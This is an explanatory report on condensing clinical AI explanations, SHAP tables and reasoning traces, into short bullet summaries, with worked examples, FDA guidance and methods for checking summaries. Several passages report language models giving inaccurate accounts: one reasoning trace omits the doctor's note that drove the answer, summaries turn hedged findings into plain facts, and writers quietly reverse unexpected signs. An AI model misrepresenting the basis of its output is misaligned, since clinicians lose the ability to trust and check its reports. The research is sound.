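# Condensing AI Explanations into Short Clinical Bullet Points: What Is Lost and How the Summary Is Checked

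## From a model's explanation to a few bullet points

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors and nurses advice about a particular patient, such as a warning that the patient may deteriorate, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, or a suggested drug. Much of the newer software uses machine learning, and the models that predict well are often too complicated for anyone to see why one patient scored higher than another. Developers therefore attach an explanation to the output, but it can run to pages of text or a long table of numbers, and the clinician may have only a minute to read it. So developers cut it to a few bullet points, usually with the help of a language model. In this report, the "source explanation" is the full version and the "short summary" is the cut version.

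### Reasoning traces and SHAP values

One kind of source explanation is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer. Users first got these traces by asking for intermediate steps, which improved answers to problems that need reasoning, and developers have since trained models to write long traces without being asked. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, gives a schematic clinical example. A patient has raised intracranial pressure, blurred vision and nausea, which point to something serious inside the skull, perhaps an aneurysm or an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked vessel). A CT scan shows no bleeding or swelling, which counts against a haemorrhage, so an ischaemic stroke is the most likely explanation. A model that wrote out these steps before answering "probable ischaemic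 stroke" would have produced a reasoning trace.

Real traces are longer and much less tidy. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) tested an error-finding tool on 13 traces of at least 28 statements each. The longest had 154 and the average was 90. Such traces contain backtracking and ideas that are tried, dropped, and sometimes picked up again.

The other kind is a feature attribution, a number for each input that measures how far it pushed the prediction up or down. In clinical work the usual choice is the SHAP value (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations). Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed SHAP values to heart specialists in a prototype warning system. The system's model takes seven blood values: NT-proBNP (which rises when the heart is under strain), haemoglobin, lactate, potassium, creatinine, pH and sodium.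 It returns the probability that a patient's chronic heart failure is about to decompensate, or worsen sharply.

SHAP values obey one arithmetic rule:

prediction = average prediction + sum of the patient's SHAP values

Take a patient with a predicted risk of 83%, and a model whose average prediction is 55%. The seven values have to account for the 28 points in between. With invented numbers, NT-proBNP might contribute +18, creatinine +6, haemoglobin +5, lactate +2, and potassium, sodium and pH −1 each, so that 55 + 18 + 6 + 5 + 2 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 83. (For some models the software does this sum in log-odds and not in percentage points. The rule is the same, but the numbers are harder to read.)

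The method comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among players who earned them jointly. To find the value for one input, it starts from the average prediction, with none of the patient's measurements known, and reveals the measurements to the model one at a time. It records how much the prediction changes when that input is revealed, then averages these changes over every possible order.

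Suppose a model has two inputs, NT-proBNP and creatinine, and the average risk is 55%. Knowing only the NT-proBNP raises the risk to 75%, knowing only the creatinine raises it to 65%, and knowing both raises it to 80%. NT-proBNP adds 20 points if it is added first and 15 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 17.5. Creatinine adds 10 or 5, so its value is 7.5. The two values sum to 25 points, the difference between 55% and 80%.

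The computation roughly doubles with each additional input. Seven inputs have 128 possible subsets and thirty have more than a billion, so in practice developers use faster procedures such as TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP.

The example also shows a weakness of the averaging: the two inputs partly carry the same information, so each adds less once the other is known, and the averaging has to split the shared part between them. Wang, Song and Wang (2026) warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* that this split can be arbitrary when inputs are strongly correlated. Their examples are systolic and mean arterial pressure, and serum creatinine and eGFR, an estimate of kidney function that laboratories usually calculate from creatinine. A clinician who sees two modest kidney entries could easily conclude that kidney function hardly matters to this patient's score,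 and a list cut to the top three might show neither entry.

### Why clinicians want it short

The best evidence on what clinicians want comes from interviews. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They showed the clinicians a prototype that issues an alert up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs trigger the hospital's early-warning score. The prototype displayed the three factors that had contributed most to each alert next to it.

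The fourteen interviewees valued explanations that were clear, plausible and actionable. Seven said that a good explanation could relieve mental overload or prompt a safety check. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional, and five wanted to take them in at a glance, with clear graphics and little text. Ten wanted data they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate. A patient's long hospital stay is a true risk factor, but one senior nurse pointed out that everybody on the unit already knows about it. Based on the interviews, Rahman and colleagues recommend bullet points or likelihood percentages for busy critical care settings, with more detail for those who ask. The counts include only people who raised a theme, so the others did not necessarily disagree.

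Haas and colleagues looked more directly at how short is too short for an explanation. They showed 15 German heart professionals three explanations of one prediction for one patient: a bar chart of the seven SHAP values, a table of counterfactuals (what-if cases with slightly different blood values and the resulting risk), and an "anchor", a three-line rule naming two blood values and the thresholds they had crossed. Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first. Seven complained that the table took too long to read, and six at first mistook its rows for measurements over time. The anchor was the quickest to read, but ten people ranked it last and ten found it too simple to be of much use, including one internist who objected, "I already knew that."

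It seems a summary can be too short as well as too long. One that names only the two most obvious factors doesn't help an experienced cardiologist, even if it is quick to read. Eight interviewees wanted a combination of formats, and one described a quick overview by default with the detail a click away, which both research teams ended up recommending in some form.

It is less clear whether the overview should be in words. One of the German cardiologists said that "visualization beats text". Wang and colleagues suggest, from judgement rather than testing, that a SHAP plot may suit a researcher but that a concise summary in plain language may suit anaesthetic work better. Both interview studies used prototypes outside real clinical work and recorded what people said they preferred, so experiments are needed to show what clinicians do with a short explanation.

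The complaint about length is stronger for reasoning traces, though it comes from a different group. Before building their tool, Chen and colleagues asked nine students, researchers and engineers to follow a trace containing errors, find the mistakes and explain them. None was recruited as a clinician. Although they used reasoning models heavily, they found the trace too long, repetitive and badly organised. Several could not connect conclusions to premises once the model had started correcting itself. They asked for something more concise, with the assumptions and turning points marked.

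The readers looked for different things. One checked whether the opening plan made sense, another went straight to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. A fixed selection of three or four points will disappoint some of these readers. Chen and colleagues think the summaries in commercial chat products strip out context that a reader needs to check the reasoning.

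### What US rules expect a clinician to be able to review

Regulation creates some pressure against shortening explanations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software for health professionals from the legal definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation in non-binding guidance dated 29 January, which replaced a version about three weeks older.

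FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the clinician quite a lot:

- the purpose of the software, and the users and patients it is meant for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of the general approach, the data behind it and the studies that validated it
- the relevant facts about this patient, with the knowns and unknowns, such as a missing or corrupted input value

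No short summary can hold all of that, and FDA does not expect one to. It advises developers to avoid information overload, put the most decision-relevant information first and make further detail available as appropriate. Agency staff described this advice as one of the additions in the new version of the guidance at a public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). A few bullets with a link to the remaining information would fit the advice well, as long as the link provides that information.

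FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive tasks to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It adds that time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against a calculator that uses weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test to estimate future cardiovascular risk. If the same calculator predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it stays under FDA oversight as a device. By the same standard, an eight-hour deterioration alert like the Australian one would also be a device. FDA therefore often does not treat a reviewable explanation as enough in the busy units where clinicians most want three bullets.

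The agency also notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether they meet the criterion. Such a test can show that clinicians understand a summary, but not that the summary correctly describes what the model did.

These expectations may change for text that a language model writes. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, no device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

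### The route from model to screen

The usual pipeline has five steps, and simpler systems leave some of them out.

The first step is to produce the source explanation. For a risk model, the developer runs SHAP on the finished prediction. A language model writes its reasoning trace before the answer, but the developer may never see the trace. Chen and colleagues checked seven providers in March 2026 and found that the chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the trace itself. Through the API, developers got the raw trace from Anthropic, a summary from OpenAI and Google, and nothing from xAI. A hospital team that builds on a model that returns only a summary is therefore condensing text that the provider has already condensed.

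The next step is to choose which parts of the explanation to keep. With SHAP values, this means sorting the inputs by the size of their contribution, ignoring the sign, and keeping the top few. The Australian prototype kept three. A trace has no numbers to sort by, so a language model typically chooses what to include and writes the summary in the same pass, which makes the choice much harder to inspect.

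The language model then writes the bullet points from the developer's prompt, which contains the selected material and instructions on length, format and tone. It turns a row such as "creatinine, +6" into "raised creatinine increases the risk". If it instead writes "raised creatinine, suggesting acute kidney injury", it has added a diagnosis that the table does not contain. A statement that the source explanation does not support is a fabrication, and important content missing from the summary is an omission.

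The more careful systems then filter the draft, using simple rules or a second language model to check for wrong numbers, reversed directions or treatment orders that the developer has ruled out. If a draft fails, the system can generate another or fall back on a fixed template.

The last step is to decide how to display the bullets, including whether they appear automatically or on request, what appears beside them, and whether the reader can click through to the source explanation. The Australian prototype produced attributions, ranked them and displayed three, so it did not need a language model.

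### Faithfulness and fidelity

Errors can occur at every step, and they fall into two groups that need different tests. Faithfulness is how well the source explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Fidelity is how well the short summary reflects the source explanation. Many papers use "faithfulness" for both, which causes confusion. Bad selection, careless writing and a filter that lets through what it should block reduce fidelity but not faithfulness, which is determined before summarising begins.

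A summary can have perfect fidelity to a model's trace and still mislead. Suppose a language model is given a chart in which the referring doctor has typed "PE?", for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. The model answers that a pulmonary embolism is likely, and its trace cites a fast heart rate, low oxygen and recent surgery. When the model is run again with only the doctor's note removed, it answers pneumonia. The note changed the answer, but the trace omits it. A bullet-point summary listing heart rate, oxygen and surgery matches the trace on every point, so it would pass any check that compares the two texts. The clinician would still believe that the model had reached its own diagnosis from those findings, when it had in effect repeated the referring doctor's guess.

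Checking whether an explanation matches the model's behavior requires access to the model, so that someone can change the input and watch the output. Checking whether a summary is faithful to the explanation requires only the two texts. The second check is easier, and a good result on it is easy to mistake for evidence that the explanation also matches the model's behavior.

In their interviews, Rahman and colleagues showed clinicians two lists of three factors for the same correct alert, each produced by a different explanation method. The top factor on one list was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, which did not appear on the other list. A developer could turn either list into accurate bullets, but comparing the bullets with the list would not show which list described the model better. The first list is plausible because it agrees with what happened to the patient, but the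 model may have reached its correct warning another way. Wang and colleagues similarly note that a heatmap explaining an image model can highlight anatomically sensible regions and still poorly reflect how the model reached its prediction.

The disagreement did not much trouble the clinicians, provided the alert was right. That attitude is defensible for an alert, which is meant to bring somebody to the bedside, where the examination does not depend on the bullet points. It is harder to defend when the bullet points are the reason for choosing one treatment over another. Twelve of the 14 clinicians indicated that they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own thinking. An explanation can gain that trust by sounding right, even if it is unfaithful, and a well-written summary of an unfaithful explanation will usually sound right.

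## What a short list must leave out

Much of what a short summary loses can be calculated without an experiment. This is clearest for SHAP values, because every row of the table has a number. A reasoning trace has no such numbers, but a worked example still shows what kinds of content tend to be left out.

### Measuring what the bullets keep

Coverage is the share of the source explanation's important content that the summary keeps. For SHAP values there is a simple formula:

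coverage = sum of the absolute SHAP values of the inputs kept ÷ sum of the absolute SHAP values of all inputs

"Absolute" means ignoring the sign, so an input that lowers the risk by 0.04 counts as much as one that raises it by 0.04.

Imagine a model with 17 inputs that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate. The average risk is 0.12 and one patient's risk is 0.31. The patient's SHAP values are:

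| Input | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Lactate | +0.10 |
| Age | +0.06 |
| Urea | +0.05 |
| Urine output | −0.04 |
| Oxygen saturation | +0.03 |
| Twelve small inputs together | −0.01 (0.11 ignoring signs) |

The values add up to 0.19, the gap between 0.12 and 0.31. Their absolute values add up to 0.39. The top five inputs account for 0.28 of that, for a coverage of 72%. The top three account for 0.21, or 54%.

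A three-bullet summary would correctly list lactate, age and urea as factors that raise this patient's risk, but it would leave out the one large factor that lowers it. The patient is still passing urine well, which is reassuring when lactate is high, because falling urine output is an early sign that the organs are short of blood.

Adding the bullets' 0.21 to the average gives 0.33, which is close to the prediction because the inputs they leave out nearly cancel. For another patient, the omitted inputs may not cancel. Suppose the average is again 0.12, the three inputs in the bullets together add 0.10, and the other fourteen subtract about 0.01 each, or 0.15 in total. The predicted risk is 0.12 + 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.07, which is well below average, even though all three bullets list inputs that raise the risk. Every bullet is correct, but a clinician who saw only the bullets would probably think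 this patient was at high risk.

Coverage here is 0.10 out of 0.25, or 40%, which is low enough that the missing inputs could outweigh the bullets. If all the bullets point the same way, this can happen only when coverage is below 50%. Above that, the missing inputs can't outweigh the bullets even if every one of them pushes in the opposite direction. The software can remove the problem by adding a line for "all other inputs combined", calculated by subtraction. That line would show −0.02 for the patient with the high lactate and −0.15 for the low-risk patient.

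*HepDecide* (Tokatlı, 2026) describes a prototype for chronic liver disease with three models, each with 12 or 13 inputs. The models predict steatohepatitis (a fatty liver that has become inflamed), cirrhosis (advanced scarring), and one-year survival with liver cancer. For each patient, the system picks the five inputs with the largest SHAP values and passes them to a language model, which writes a short narrative. Tokatlı kept five because they fit on one dashboard panel and in a one-sentence narrative, and because the top five accounted for 57.9%, 72.6% and 69.0% of the total attribution in the three models.

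If all twelve inputs mattered equally, any five would account for 42%, so 57.9% is not far above an even spread. These percentages are also averages over patients. The system chooses a new top five for each patient, so typical coverage is probably a little higher, but it could still fall below 50% for a patient whose risk comes from many small contributions.

### Losses that coverage does not count

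"Raised lactate increases the risk" is short for "increases it compared with the average patient", and the bullet rarely specifies which patients were averaged. Suppose the developer had used intensive care patients as the reference, with an average risk of 0.35. The model, the patient and the prediction of 0.31 would be the same, but the SHAP values would have to add up to −0.04. Some inputs that raised the risk would now raise it less, or lower it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, argues that this dependence on the reference is a fault only if researchers omit the reference or present the values as the only possible ones. By that standard, leaving the reference out of the summary introduces a fault that the original table didn't have.

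Correlated inputs, such as the kidney measures creatinine and eGFR, have to share credit, and how they share it depends on a technical choice. To calculate a SHAP value, the software treats some measurements as unknown and fills them in, either with values from any patients in a background sample or only with values that fit what is already known about this patient. According to *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), the first method shows roughly what the model uses and the second roughly what the data contain, and neither is the single correct one.

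Suppose a model uses creatinine and ignores eGFR, and kidney function adds 0.08 to a patient's risk. If the two measurements track each other perfectly, filling gaps with values from any patient gives creatinine 0.08 and eGFR 0. Filling them with values consistent with the patient's known measurements gives each 0.04. If an input needs 0.05 to make the top three, kidney function appears on the list only under the first method. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports a worse problem, in which SHAP sometimes gives one of two correlated inputs a positive value and the other a negative one, and warns that this makes a list of top features hard to trust. Adding the values of related inputs before ranking them would solve the kidney example, since the total is 0.08 either way.

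A short list of SHAP values also cannot show interactions. Suppose two drugs are harmless on their own but together raise the risk of a bleed from 5% to 25%. With a patient who takes neither as the baseline, each drug gets a SHAP value of +10 points. A clinician who reads "drug A raises the risk" and "drug B raises the risk" might expect stopping one drug to remove half of the extra risk, but it would remove all of it. The interaction is already missing from the full table of SHAP values, which would show the same two numbers if the drugs acted separately and each added 10 points. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists interaction and correlation as the two things that a Shapley value alone cannot capture.

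The ranking can also be uncertain. With many inputs, the software often has to estimate SHAP values from a sample of the possible combinations, so the top few it selects may be wrong. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) treats selecting them as a separate statistical problem. In the lactate example, urea (0.05) takes third place and urine output (0.04) just misses it. An error of about 0.01 in each could swap them, and the clinician would then see one reassuring bullet instead of none. Exact methods for tree-based models avoid this sampling error.

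The model's uncertainty remains even when the method is exact. Tokatlı tested the cirrhosis model on 121 patients, only five of whom had cirrhosis. It ranked a patient with cirrhosis above one without 81% of the time (confidence interval 52% to 100%). FIB-4, a simple formula that uses age, platelets and two liver enzymes, did so 92% of the time on the same patients. A clinician who saw those figures would probably give the five bullets less weight.

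### A reasoning trace cut to three bullets

Suppose a man comes to hospital short of breath three weeks after a hip replacement, and a doctor asks a language model for the likely cause. The model writes a long trace and answers "pulmonary embolism". Six points in the trace matter for what the doctor does next:

1. The man has sudden chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in (pleuritic pain).
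2. His D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting, is high.
3. He had surgery recently.
4. The model favoured heart failure at first and never excluded it, because there is no NT-proBNP result.
5. His kidney function is unknown, and the scan that would confirm an embolism uses a contrast dye that can harm weak kidneys.
6. The model is only moderately confident in pulmonary embolism.

The short summary contains points 1 to 3, which are all true and all support the answer. The doctor might reasonably order the scan straight away and start a blood thinner. The summary leaves out every reason to hesitate, much as urine output was left out for the patient with the high lactate.

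The summary leaves out a rival diagnosis, heart failure. Traces often contain little evidence for alternatives to begin with, and a summary can't supply evidence that the trace never mentions. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) had language models predict whether 3,228 patients would die in hospital. One model ended 72% of its rationales with a flat verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", and another ended 44% that way. The reasoning tended to cite only the evidence for that verdict. The researchers then trained a model to write a separate rationale for each outcome. Clinicians rated these two-sided rationales 0.62 points more helpful than one-sided ones, and no less correct.

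The doctor also can't see that the model reversed an earlier conclusion. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such reversals affect the answer by rerunning a model 100 times from each sentence of a reasoning trace, with that sentence and with a different one in its place. In 20 traces on hard maths problems, sentences that set a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step shifted the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. A list of clinical findings keeps mostly recalled facts. Medical reasoning may work differently, but if it follows the same pattern, a typical summary leaves out the sentences that most affected the answer.

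A summary can easily fail to mention missing data because nothing in the chart draws attention to them. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, warns that omitting safety-critical information, such as a contraindication, may do as much harm as making something up. Failing to mention that kidney function is unknown is this kind of omission, and FDA wants developers to show such "unknowns." Feature attributions can also hide missing data. Only 305 of the 605 patients behind Tokatlı's steatohepatitis and cirrhosis models had a creatinine result, and the software estimated the rest from similar patients. Creatinine is among the top five inputs for both models, so a bullet that names it could refer to an estimate rather than a laboratory result.

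The loss of hedges, such as the moderate confidence in point 6, has the best evidence. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 findings that the writer had hedged or ruled out, such as "possible pneumonia". They asked three language models to summarise the documents for a clinician taking over the patient's care. The summaries kept 50% to 55% of the findings. Of those, 43% to 46% kept their original level of certainty, and about 40% became plain statements of fact. Fewer than one in four of the original findings therefore came through with their certainty intact. When the researchers told the models to preserve uncertain statements, this rose to between 33% and 42%.

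The models mostly erred by dropping hedges, and added extra hedging to only about 2% of the findings they kept. When asked directly, one model picked the right level of certainty 78% of the time, so it could usually recognise the hedges it dropped. The study has limits. It tested models from 2025 on clinical notes and reports, not reasoning traces, and a rule-based program labelled the findings. The labels were 82% accurate in a sample that reviewers checked, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

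The last thing a short list leaves out is how the steps depend on each other. Surgery itself raises D-dimer, often for weeks, so points 2 and 3 are not independent reasons to suspect a clot, although they look independent as separate bullets. Similarly, the model's confidence is only moderate partly because heart failure is still possible, and a summary that kept point 6 but not point 4 would leave the doctor wondering why.

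The clinical reasoning rubric in *ClinDEF* (2025) supports treating points 4 to 6 as essential. It caps the score of an answer that misses a dangerous diagnosis, or that doesn't label a diagnosis as preliminary when the evidence is limited. For handling uncertainty, it gives ten points to an answer that identifies the source of the doubt, has a specific plan to resolve it and documents that the patient was told about the risk. An answer that hides the doubt behind absolute language gets three or four points, and one that doesn't mention the doubt gets two.

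### Omission, fabrication and distortion

All the bullets so far have been true, and the harm came from omission, but a summary can also contain errors. Mentioning a swollen calf in the breathlessness summary would be a fabrication, because nothing in the trace supports it. Writing "heart failure excluded" would be a distortion, because it changes the model's conclusion about a condition that the trace does discuss.

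Common distortions of SHAP values include listing factors in the wrong order, such as age before lactate, and reversing the direction of a factor's effect. For the patient with the high lactate, urine output lowered the risk, but a language model might well list it among the factors that raised it, because its training text often describes poor urine output as dangerous.

A subtler distortion turns an association into a cause. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which patients eat breakfast before a blood glucose test. In their invented data, 15% of the patients have diabetes, and:

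glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate eaten + 40 if the patient has diabetes + random noise

When a patient's reading is 135, the likelihood of diabetes depends on what they ate for breakfast. After a light breakfast (25 units of carbohydrate), the formula gives about 95 for a patient without diabetes and 135 for a patient with it, so diabetes is almost certain. After a heavy breakfast (100 units), it gives 125 and 165, so diabetes is very unlikely, because the meal explains the high reading. Carbohydrate therefore gets a negative SHAP value when the patient has eaten a lot. This describes the prediction correctly, but it would be absurd for a summary to call a large breakfast a "protective factor".

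Anyone would notice the mistake here, but it is harder to spot with urea, where a reader can easily go from "urea raises the predicted risk" to "lowering the urea would help". Sarpong and Commey found similar claims in published research, including the claim that changing an input by one unit would change the prediction by that input's SHAP value. SHAP values don't support any of these claims without strong extra assumptions about cause and effect.

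In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) gave language models the top four rows of a SHAP table and asked them to suggest why each input might have mattered. The suggestions may be sensible, but they come from the language models' general knowledge, and the table cannot support them. Automated scores that compare the text with those four rows also can't detect information lost by omitting the other rows.

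Studies of AI-written clinical documents classify these errors differently. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, which examined ward round records for poisoned patients, counts anything that contradicts the chart as a fabrication. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, which examined summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, puts contradictions in a separate category. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* has separate categories for distorted content and for statements attributed to the wrong person, and found no omissions. Fabrication rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the definitions match.

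### The case for dropping most of it

A short list should leave out most of a long trace. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) cut off correct traces after each step and made the model answer immediately. Across four models and two sets of maths problems, they could remove an average of 61% to 93% of the steps and still get the right answer. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, at least half of the traces needed only their first step. When a different model read the shortened trace, the removable share fell to between 31% and 60%, so some of the apparent redundancy depends on which model reads the trace. The researchers attribute the excess to training that rewards a correct answer whatever its length, and so does not encourage a model to stop.

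*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. Inefficient reasoning, meaning steps that were removable or in a poor order, made up 49% of a trace on average, while useful checking and exploration made up less than 7%. Chen and colleagues' interviews showed that readers also have trouble with the excess.

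But these studies measure what information a model needs to reach its answer, and a doctor deciding whether to accept that answer needs different information. Given points 1 to 3, the model would very likely still answer "pulmonary embolism", so the missing kidney result could count as redundant by Zhai and colleagues' measure.

A better selection doesn't need more bullets. The breathlessness case fits into three:

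- Pulmonary embolism moderately likely: sudden pleuritic pain, recent surgery, high D-dimer (which surgery can also cause).
- Heart failure, the model's first choice, not excluded: no NT-proBNP result.
- Kidney function unknown: check before a contrast scan.

So does the patient with the high lactate:

- Risk 0.31, compared with 0.12 for the average patient.
- Lactate, age and urea raise it by 0.21 in total.
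- Good urine output lowers it by 0.04, and the other 13 inputs add 0.02 between them.

These bullets are longer than the originals, but a clinician can read either set in well under a minute. The software can fill in the lactate bullets from the table with a fixed template. The breathlessness bullets are harder to produce reliably because a language model has to find the doubts and gaps in the trace and keep them. A developer can tell the model to do this in the prompt, but in Du and colleagues' tests a similar instruction still left most hedged or negated findings missing or altered.

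## Automated scoring of attribution summaries

A SHAP table gives the correct importance rank for every input, the direction in which it pushed the prediction, and the patient's actual measurement. Ordinary code can't compare a prose summary with this table, so the usual solution is to have a second language model convert the summary back into a table.

### The extraction check

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues developed this extraction check for SHAP narratives in 2024. The writing model receives the top four rows of the SHAP table, along with each input's average value and a short description. It writes about ten sentences, under instructions to make the order and direction of the inputs clear and to suggest why each one might matter. A second model, the extractor, then receives the finished text and a list of the risk model's inputs, but not the SHAP values. For each input that the text mentions,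 it returns:

- the rank that the text implies, counting from 0 for the most important
- the sign, +1 if the text describes the input as raising the prediction and −1 if it describes the input as lowering it
- the value, meaning the measurement itself, or a blank if the text gives no number
- the assumption, a one-sentence version of any reason the text offers, or a blank

Ordinary code compares the rank, sign and value with the original table. The formula is the same for all three:

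agreement = Σ δ(x, x*) ÷ (n − number of blanks)

Here n is the number of inputs the extractor found, x is what it extracted for an input, and x* is the true entry. δ is 1 if x and x* match and 0 otherwise, and the sum skips blanks.

The patient with the high lactate might be 78 years old, with a lactate of 4.2 mmol/L and a urea of 15 mmol/L. The summary might read, "The patient's age of 78 contributes most to the raised risk, followed by a lactate of 2.4 and a urea of 15."

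| Input | True rank, sign, value | Extracted rank, sign, value |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0, +1, 4.2 | 1, +1, 2.4 |
| Age | 1, +1, 78 | 0, +1, 78 |
| Urea | 2, +1, 15 | 2, +1, 15 |

Rank agreement is 1/3, sign agreement 3/3 and value agreement 2/3. The swap counts as two errors because moving one input displaces another. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues advise some caution with rank scores for this reason. The wrong lactate value counts as only one error, though a clinician would probably care more about it, since 4.2 is much more alarming than 2.4.

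The formula can also give perfect scores to a summary that contains a serious omission or a fabrication. If the summary had mentioned "a raised lactate" without a number, value agreement would have been 2/2. A summary that mentioned only the lactate, correctly, would score 100% on every measure, because n counts only the inputs that appear in the text. If the extractor returns an input that the risk model doesn't have, the code drops it from the calculation, so a fabricated input doesn't lower the score.

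### Testing the extractor

The check depends on the extractor reading the text correctly, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested GPT-4o in that role. They shuffled the SHAP values among the inputs before passing the table to the writer, producing 60 narratives that should disagree with the true table. The check flagged all 60. They then ran it on 60 narratives that team members had written by hand, and it flagged eight. Seven of those contained real mistakes or wording too ambiguous to settle, and one was a false alarm.

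This was a fairly easy test, because shuffling a table tends to put several errors into one narrative and the check had to detect only one of them. The researchers also assumed that the 52 handwritten narratives that passed were correct, so the test doesn't measure how often the check misses a single small error.

A simpler approach is to show a language model the table and the text and ask for a grade. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) tried this with GPT-4o in *Explingo*. The grader regularly missed a wrong direction when the values beside it were right, and it marked down accurate narratives that left some values out. The researchers had to add explicit instructions on both points. An extraction check leaves the comparison to code, which won't miss a reversed sign once the extractor has recorded it.

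### Results by model

The data sets in the 2024 study concerned school students, credit applicants and football matches, with 20 cases from each. These are the average agreement scores for the first two:

| Writer | Students: rank, sign, value | Credit: rank, sign, value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98%, 97%, 100% | 94%, 100%, 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98%, 97%, 100% | 86%, 98%, 95% |
| Mistral Large | 77%, 99%, 100% | 92%, 99%, 96% |
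| Llama 3 70B | 81%, 91%, 100% | 81%, 99%, 99% |
| Human writers | 99%, 94%, 97% | 96%, 100%, 91% |

(The paper's table for football repeats the student figures.) Order was the hardest thing to get right, and the human writers made mistakes too. A brief prompt with the same data but few rules lowered rank agreement across the four models from 82–93% to 64–80%, and sign agreement from 96–99% to 77–92%.

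The most worrying result came from a test in which the researchers reversed every sign and the order of importance in the table before giving it to the models, then scored the models' text against the original table. A model that copied the reversed table faithfully would have scored close to zero. Rank agreement fell to 6% or less, but sign agreement was still between 15% and 31%. The models had often changed a sign back to the one that made sense, particularly when the reversed table showed that failing earlier classes helped a student to pass.

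Clinical risk models can assign unexpected signs for real reasons. A hospital's model might give a known heart condition a negative SHAP value because staff watched those patients more closely. Clinicians ought to see this, and a writer that "corrects" the sign hides it. An extraction check would at least catch the change. Measuring the text's similarity to a human-written narrative would be much less useful. Reversing everything lowered the main similarity score by only about 1%, because both versions mention the same inputs in much the same words.

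### Why perplexity is a weak test of added reasons

Since the SHAP table can't confirm the extracted assumptions, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to score them by perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a piece of text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Each p is the probability that the model assigns to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. The hope was that unreasonable claims would have higher perplexity than sensible ones. For example, "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

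Perplexity worked as a check when the researchers rewrote 47 assumptions by hand to make them unreasonable, rising for 42 of them. It did not work on the narratives with reversed signs, where it rose for some writers and fell for others. This is probably because a language model given a reversed sign to explain writes a plausible justification rather than an obvious falsehood. To explain why a high lactate lowers a patient's risk, for example, it might write that the heart can use lactate as fuel. That statement is true and would have low perplexity, but it doesn't make a high lactate reassuring.

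Spelling and unusual phrasing also affect perplexity, so it is poorly suited to clinical shorthand. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) tried it again in a pilot, found differences too small to interpret, and dropped it.

### Sending the errors back to the writer

He and Martens used the extraction check to correct narratives as well as score them. They started with 100 narratives about five data sets, two of them medical (diabetes and stroke). One language model extracts the ranks, signs and values, and code compares them with the table. The system then sends the writer a list of errors, such as a wrong value for a named input. The writer revises the text, and the system checks it again.

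The best results came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the simplest version of this loop:

| | Before | One revision | Two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank agreement | 90.5% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| Sign agreement | 95.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Value agreement | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Narratives with an error, out of 100 | 30 | 6 | 3 |

The number of flawed narratives fell from seven to none for stroke and from five to one for diabetes. Other models needed more detailed feedback. Mistral Medium 3.1's rank score fell from 90% to 89% when the feedback only named the errors, but reached 98% when the feedback also gave the correction.

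An extra agent that asked for smoother prose made the results worse. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, rank agreement fell from 91% to 86% in one version of the system and to 88% in another, and 28 and 25 narratives, respectively, still had errors at the end. The agent tended to group the favourable factors together, which disrupts the order of importance. I would not call that a clear mistake in every setting, because a clinician may well prefer to read everything that raises the risk and then everything that lowers it.

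 A layout like that loses rank points unless the text also makes the sizes clear.

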